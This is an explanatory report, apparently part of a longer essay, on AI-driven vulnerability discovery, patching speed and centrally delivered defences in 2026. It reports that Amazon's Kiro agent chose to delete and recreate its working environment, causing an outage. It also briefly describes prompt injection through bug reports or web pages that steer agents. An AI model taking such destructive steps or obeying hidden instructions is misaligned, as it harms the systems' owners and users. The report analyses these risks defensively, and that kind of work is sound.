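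Hospital losses can also be compared by downtime instead of dollars. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average disruption after a successful attack at more than 24 days. If each of the 759 hospitals in Tully and colleagues' study was down for the median 5.1 hours, the total was about 160 days, or as much as seven such attacks. The true total was probably higher, because some hospitals took more than two days to recover. But many lost only a few online services, while a ransomware attack can disable nearly everything. Britain's National Health Service lost £92 million and almost 20,000 appointments to the 2017 WannaCry attack, which spread through a flaw Microsoft had patched two months earlier, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*.

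Judging by British national figures, a small improvement in security could also save enough to offset a rare outage. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* cites a government-published estimate that malicious incidents cost UK businesses £14.7 billion a year. If faster patching prevented 1% of that, it would save £147 million a year, enough to cover a £1 billion cloud outage about every seven years. But the £14.7 billion also includes attacks that patching can't prevent.

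TechIntelPro's *CyberCube and Munich Re 2025 systemic cyber risks report summary* reports that experts in the Munich Re survey thought patching, dividing networks into separate sections and keeping good backups could together reduce the likelihood and cost of widespread malware attacks by 50–80%. This estimate doesn't isolate the effect of patching, or of patching a week sooner.

To fill in the formula properly, researchers would need to know how many break-ins used a flaw after its patch came out, how many days after the patch each break-in happened, and what it cost. They would also need the failure rate of pushed updates and the extra harm from having many customers down at once. Insurers are well placed to work out the break-in figures. They pay claims for both break-ins and outages, and some already ask customers how quickly they patch. If they recorded the flaw behind each break-in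 and the date the customer installed the fix, they could compare losses among fast and slow patchers of similar size.

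## AI-found flaws and AI defences delivered from the centre in 2026

The number of break-ins that faster patching can prevent depends partly on how many flaws attackers know about and how soon they can exploit them. AI has helped attackers find more flaws and exploit them sooner, but it has also helped vendors fix far more flaws than before. This raises the hope that a few large suppliers can protect most of the world's devices before slow institutions act.

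### More flaws found and fixed

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, both released in June 2026, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), one flaw that its AI agents found early in the year had been in the code for over 13 years. An attacker who had already taken over the part of the browser that displays web pages could have used the flaw to read files on the computer.

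Microsoft averaged around 100 fixes a month in late 2025. In July 2026 it released 570, a record at the time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google*. It released more than 1,400 in October, and November's 1,093 brought the year's total to over 5,100.

These totals don't show how many attacks the fixes prevented. Krebs on Security quotes Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells patching software, as saying that the public catalogue had gained about 95,000 flaws in 2026 by 10 November, while CISA had added only 217 to its list of flaws that attackers have used. At that rate, attackers would have used only two or three of the 1,072 Chrome bugs. The true number would probably be higher, because CISA can't know of every attack and browser flaws are especially valuable to attackers. Still, most of the bugs would probably never have harmed anyone.

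The security company VulnCheck found that flaws discovered by AI were no more or less likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026 (CyberScoop, 2026). Google found that they were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*. The two results are compatible, since a vendor may fix a dangerous flaw before anyone attacks it.

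### From an AI finding to a released fix

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps. MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding flaws in its code, uses more than 100 of them, running on several different models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes five stages:

1. The system indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get in.
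2. "Auditor" agents search those places for possible flaws and record their evidence.
3. Other agents argue for and against each finding.
4. The system merges findings that describe the same flaw.
5. Where possible, agents build an input that triggers the flaw and run it to prove that the flaw is real.

One of the flaws MDASH found involved six files of Windows code. A program copied a record containing the address of some data, but didn't copy the data itself. Two parts of the program later released the same memory, which an attacker could have used to take control of the computer. An agent reading only one of the files would have seen nothing wrong. The best clue was a similar operation elsewhere in the code that made the copy correctly.

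At Microsoft, confirmed findings go to the engineers responsible for the code. AI tools suggest a fix, look for related mistakes and pick the tests that the change is most likely to affect, but people still review the code. The fix then goes through the usual testing and monthly release. At Google, AI agents assess bug reports, write fixes and criticise the results before a developer reviews them. The process takes one to two days from assessing a bug to releasing the fix.

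Providers can fix hosted software without customers having to install a patch. Customers who run their own software should expect more emergency updates outside the monthly schedule, according to Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*.

Microsoft tested MDASH on a private program with 21 planted flaws, and it found all 21 without a false alarm. It also rediscovered 27 of 28 known flaws in one Windows component and all seven in another. These are strong results for code that experts had already studied closely, but Microsoft had designed MDASH's agents using past flaws and their patches, which may have included some of these 35. The samples are also small, and a perfect score on seven flaws is compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%. MDASH scored 88% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, but each task included a description of the flaw, so the score measures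 the ability to trigger flaws more than the ability to find them.

Human review limits how far this process can speed up. At two hours each, reviewing October's 1,400 fixes would occupy about 17 people full time for the month. Microsoft can assign that many people, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source project in the evenings can't.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to secure their software before attackers had anything similar. The partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the bank JPMorgan, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one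 version of its Firefox browser.

Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source projects, but the results came much more slowly. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the number of findings with Anthropic's public ledger after nearly five months.

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings Anthropic reported | 26,153 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 |
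| – reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 2,096 |
| – withdrawn | 245 |
| – marked as fixed | 202 |
| – not yet reported, or duplicates | 193 |

Anthropic's dashboard listed more fixes, 421, but that is still under 2% of the findings. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, notes that the ledger has more withdrawn findings than fixed ones and questions Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of checked findings are real. Comparing the two counts is a poor test of that claim, because Anthropic can withdraw a mistaken finding at once, while a fix may take weeks. Withdrawn findings make up 9% of the ledger, about the share to expect if Anthropic's figure is right, though maintainers may yet reject others.

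His criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. A company that used Claude's ratings to decide what to patch first would treat nearly twice as many flaws as urgent as the maintainers' ratings justify.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking most of its claims.

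The repairs are slow partly because of who owns the code. By May, a serious open-source flaw took an average of two weeks to patch. Around the same time, companies using Claude Security, a tool based on a generally available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers. AI therefore shortens the process most when one company finds the flaw, writes the fix and distributes it.

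### Attacks within minutes of a fix

Attackers can use similar tools. In May 2026, Google said it had for the first time identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop (Google, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its early discovery of the exploit may have prevented this. In November, Google described an AI system that turned security patches into exploits with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

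An attacker may sometimes not need the finished patch. According to Willison (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, shared a fix for discussion and within about ten minutes saw what looked like attempts to exploit the flaw on a website. Automated scanners probe websites all the time, so the timing on one site could be a coincidence. But Schneier (2026) reports in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about.

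This makes it harder to coordinate repairs. Researchers normally give a vendor up to 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, partly because they assume nobody else has found it. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues that such assumptions no longer hold (The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*). Open-source projects have a particular problem because their developers usually discuss fixes in public. Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes privately, releasing continuously and blocking attacks at the network edge until users have updated.

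Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes flaws that have built up over decades. It advised them to start with internet-facing systems and to automate updates where possible (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). The NCSC calls this approach, which includes hotpatching, "update by default" (National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*). It recommends replacing systems that no longer receive updates or renewing vendor support for them (SC Media).

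Turning on automatic updates is cheap and quick for an office laptop, but replacing an unsupported system can take years. An organization could therefore turn on automatic updates everywhere it can and still have its most vulnerable machines unprotected when the wave arrives.

Patching also matters more than it used to. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that attackers now get in more often through software flaws than with stolen passwords, according to ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. A security manager quoted in the article says that customers don't install fixes any faster when vendors produce them faster.

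### Patches, detection rules and agents

Suppliers can use AI to produce a patch, a rule that detects or blocks an attack, or an agent that works on the customer's own systems. Each can remove different delays.

| What the supplier delivers | Delay it can remove | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written patch | The vendor's wait for an engineer to write a fix | The customer's testing, approval and restart |
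| AI-derived detection rule | The wait for a patch, and usually the customer's approval | Installing the patch later; dealing with false alarms |
| AI agent on the customer's systems | Reading release notes, matching patches to machines, testing and scheduling | Deciding what the agent may do and how much downtime is acceptable |

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is one of the few public tests of AI-written patches. In the final in August 2025, the teams' automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80%. Several members of the winning team later joined the Microsoft group that built MDASH. Models have improved a great deal since the final, so the success rate is probably out of date. But a patch can stop the known attack and pass every test while leaving a variant of the flaw open or breaking a feature that nobody tested.

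The 2026 totals count the fixes that vendors released, so they don't measure how many of the AI-written ones were correct. To measure that, vendors could use Beattie and colleagues' method and compare how often they later revise or withdraw AI-written and human-written patches.

The more fixes a release contains, the more reliable each fix needs to be. If one fix in 500 breaks something, a release with 100 fixes has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad fix, and a release with 1,400 has a 94% chance. To keep the risk at 18% in the larger release, only one fix in 7,000 could be bad. Microsoft's fixes cover many products, though, so most customers don't install all 1,400.

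Microsoft can limit the damage from a bad update with Known Issue Rollback, which undoes one faulty change and leaves the rest in place. This works well when the fault is in a new feature. If the security fix itself causes the problem, undoing it reopens the vulnerability.

**Detection rules.** A supplier that finds a flaw with AI can also write a rule that blocks attacks on it. Microsoft already adds such protections to its Defender security software where it can, and gives other security companies information to prepare their own. These rules can reach customers before they finish testing the patch, as Cloudflare's rule for the React flaw did in December 2025.

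A rule that blocks things automatically has to be far more accurate than a system that finds flaws for people to check. If 9% of MDASH's or Claude's findings were wrong, engineers would waste some time, but a blocking rule with that error rate would be unusable. If a rule runs on 10 million computers and checks 1,000 actions a day on each, wrongly blocking one harmless action in a million would cause 10,000 false alarms a day. If attackers tried to break into 50 of those computers each day, over 99% of the rule's blocks would be mistakes. With one error in a billion, the rule would cause ten false alarms a day, and about one block in six would be a mistake.

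Field data on false alarms are scarce, but individual failures give some idea of the damage. In January 2023, a faulty Defender rule wrongly flagged program shortcuts as signs of an attack and deleted them from many business computers. Microsoft's correction to the rule didn't bring the shortcuts back, so administrators had to restore them. AI could test new rules against records of normal activity before release, but it could also produce so many rules that even a low error rate causes frequent trouble.

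An AI agent with access to a customer's systems could avoid much of the delay that the Australian health agency recorded. It could read the release notes, find the servers that need the patch, test it on a copy, ask the business side for a time to install it and remind people who haven't replied. If the patch failed, the agent could diagnose the fault and undo the change. ITPro quotes specialists who expect AI to help with several of these tasks, as long as the organization limits what the AI may do.

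People would still have to make some decisions. A hospital, for example, would have to decide whether the agent may restart a server without permission. Requiring approval each time would bring back the old delay at that step, but without approval a mistake could take effect before anyone notices.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes in December 2025, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Citing people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported that a system used by customers was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed human error, saying that an engineer had given the tool broader access than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said the problem affected only a service for tracking costs, in one of its two regions in mainland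 China, and denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage.

Neither side disputes that the agent was involved. The incident was far smaller than AWS's October 2025 outage in Northern Virginia. Amazon is right that better access controls would have prevented it, but those controls matter more for an agent, which may take a drastic step that most engineers would first discuss with a colleague. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the delay that agents are supposed to remove.

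### Can a few suppliers protect billions of devices?

Anthropic argues that its partners reduce the risk for organizations that depend on widely used software, and so for billions of people, by fixing flaws in that software. Chrome is the best example, because a single company can use AI to find a flaw, fix it within two days and send out the fix without users having to know about it. If most important software worked like this, it would matter much less that institutions are slow to patch.

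Many in the industry expect AI to favour defenders in the longer term, because vendors can check code before they release it. Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever, but warns of a dangerous period first, while attackers use AI against existing software (deSouza (2026)).

During that period, each published fix protects customers who install it but helps attackers find the flaw in everyone else's systems. Suppose 1,000 organizations run a program with a flaw that only the vendor's AI has found. If the vendor does nothing, attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw within a year, which would expose all 1,000 organizations, so the expected number exposed is 100. If the vendor publishes a fix, attackers have a 90% chance of turning it into an exploit, but only the organizations that haven't yet installed it are exposed.

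| Organizations that install the fix in time | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 9 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 50% | 450 |

With these invented figures, publishing the fix helps greatly if 99% of organizations install it in time, but makes things worse if only half do. About half of business computers had installed a Windows update after two weeks. However, if AI gives attackers a 50% chance of finding the flaw on their own, doing nothing exposes an average of 500 organizations, and publishing the fix is better even if only half install it in time. The case for publishing fixes gets stronger as attackers get better at finding flaws, but the benefit still depends mostly on installation. Hosted services avoid the problem because the supplier can repair them without giving attackers a patch to study.

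Much of the software attackers use to get in is also harder to update than a browser. According to Goettl, roughly four in ten of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in operating systems, browsers, server platforms and software on users' computers, which organizations can patch quickly if they do so continuously. Another 44% were in edge devices, such as firewalls, and in tools for managing or accessing computers remotely. A supplier can push updates to a firewall, but restarting it may cut off everyone behind it, so customers have good reason to want control over the timing.

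Unsupported systems are at the most risk. When Microsoft's AI finds a flaw in the current version of a product, an older version, such as those on many German Exchange servers, may contain the same code but receive no fix. Attackers can then study the patch for the current version to find the flaw in the older one. If AI makes patches easier to write, vendors could support old versions for longer, but somebody would still have to test the patches on the hospital equipment or billing programs that depend on those versions.

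Even Chrome updates don't take effect until people restart the browser. Google acknowledges that this delay can contribute significantly to the risk now that fixing and releasing a patch takes only a day or two.

Early access to the best models is another weakness in the argument. Giving it first to the largest suppliers makes sense because each fix protects so many people, but attackers may then turn to smaller suppliers whose code nobody has checked. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards, so the first partners had about two months' head start. In the post that Schneier discussed, Madhavapeddy was still asking the project to give the OCaml team access, as a commenter there pointed out. US congressman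 Josh Gottheimer argued that contracts shouldn't stop anyone with early access from warning others about urgent risks.

AI can also lead many suppliers to make the same mistake. If Microsoft, Google and Cisco all use the same model to review their code, they may all miss the same kind of flaw, and using several suppliers would protect customers less than it seems to. MDASH reduces this risk by having different models check one another's findings. But two models trained on much the same public code could still miss the same flaws, just as CrowdStrike's tests and validator shared a wrong assumption.

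Some centrally delivered defences depend less on getting each patch out in time. Google is adding protections to Chrome that make whole types of memory error harder to exploit. It hopes that one of them will neutralize up to 90% of a common type in part of the browser's graphics system, though with some loss of speed. It is also rewriting parts that have had many flaws, such as image and font decoding, in Rust, a language that prevents most such errors. One update of this kind can protect users against flaws nobody has found yet, and attackers learn less from it than from a thousand separate fixes. Users still have to install it, but a week's delay matters less if no particular attack is under way.

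A central AI defence also gives attackers new reasons to target the supplier. Anthropic's 26,153 findings included more than 23,000 that weren't yet in its ledger. Some were surely mistaken or minor, but anyone who stole the full list would have details of thousands of real flaws before most of the maintainers did. Any large vendor's queue of confirmed flaws carries the same risk. Suppliers can reduce it by keeping the findings in separate, closely guarded systems, or by searching for flaws no faster than they can fix them, though searching more slowly would leave some flaws for attackers to find first.

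Agents that can change code or customers' systems are targets too. An attacker might hide instructions in a bug report or web page that the agent reads, to make it do something its owner never intended. Suppliers therefore need to limit what an agent can do even when it appears to be working normally, for example by not letting it sign or release updates.

Automation also makes suppliers more dependent on one another. Chrome uses more than 2,300 pieces of outside software, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. Google has begun moving all of them to automatic updates so that fixes for known flaws reach Chrome's users sooner. But a hijacked package could also reach the browser sooner, and then more than a billion people. Google plans to check for signs of tampering before accepting updates.
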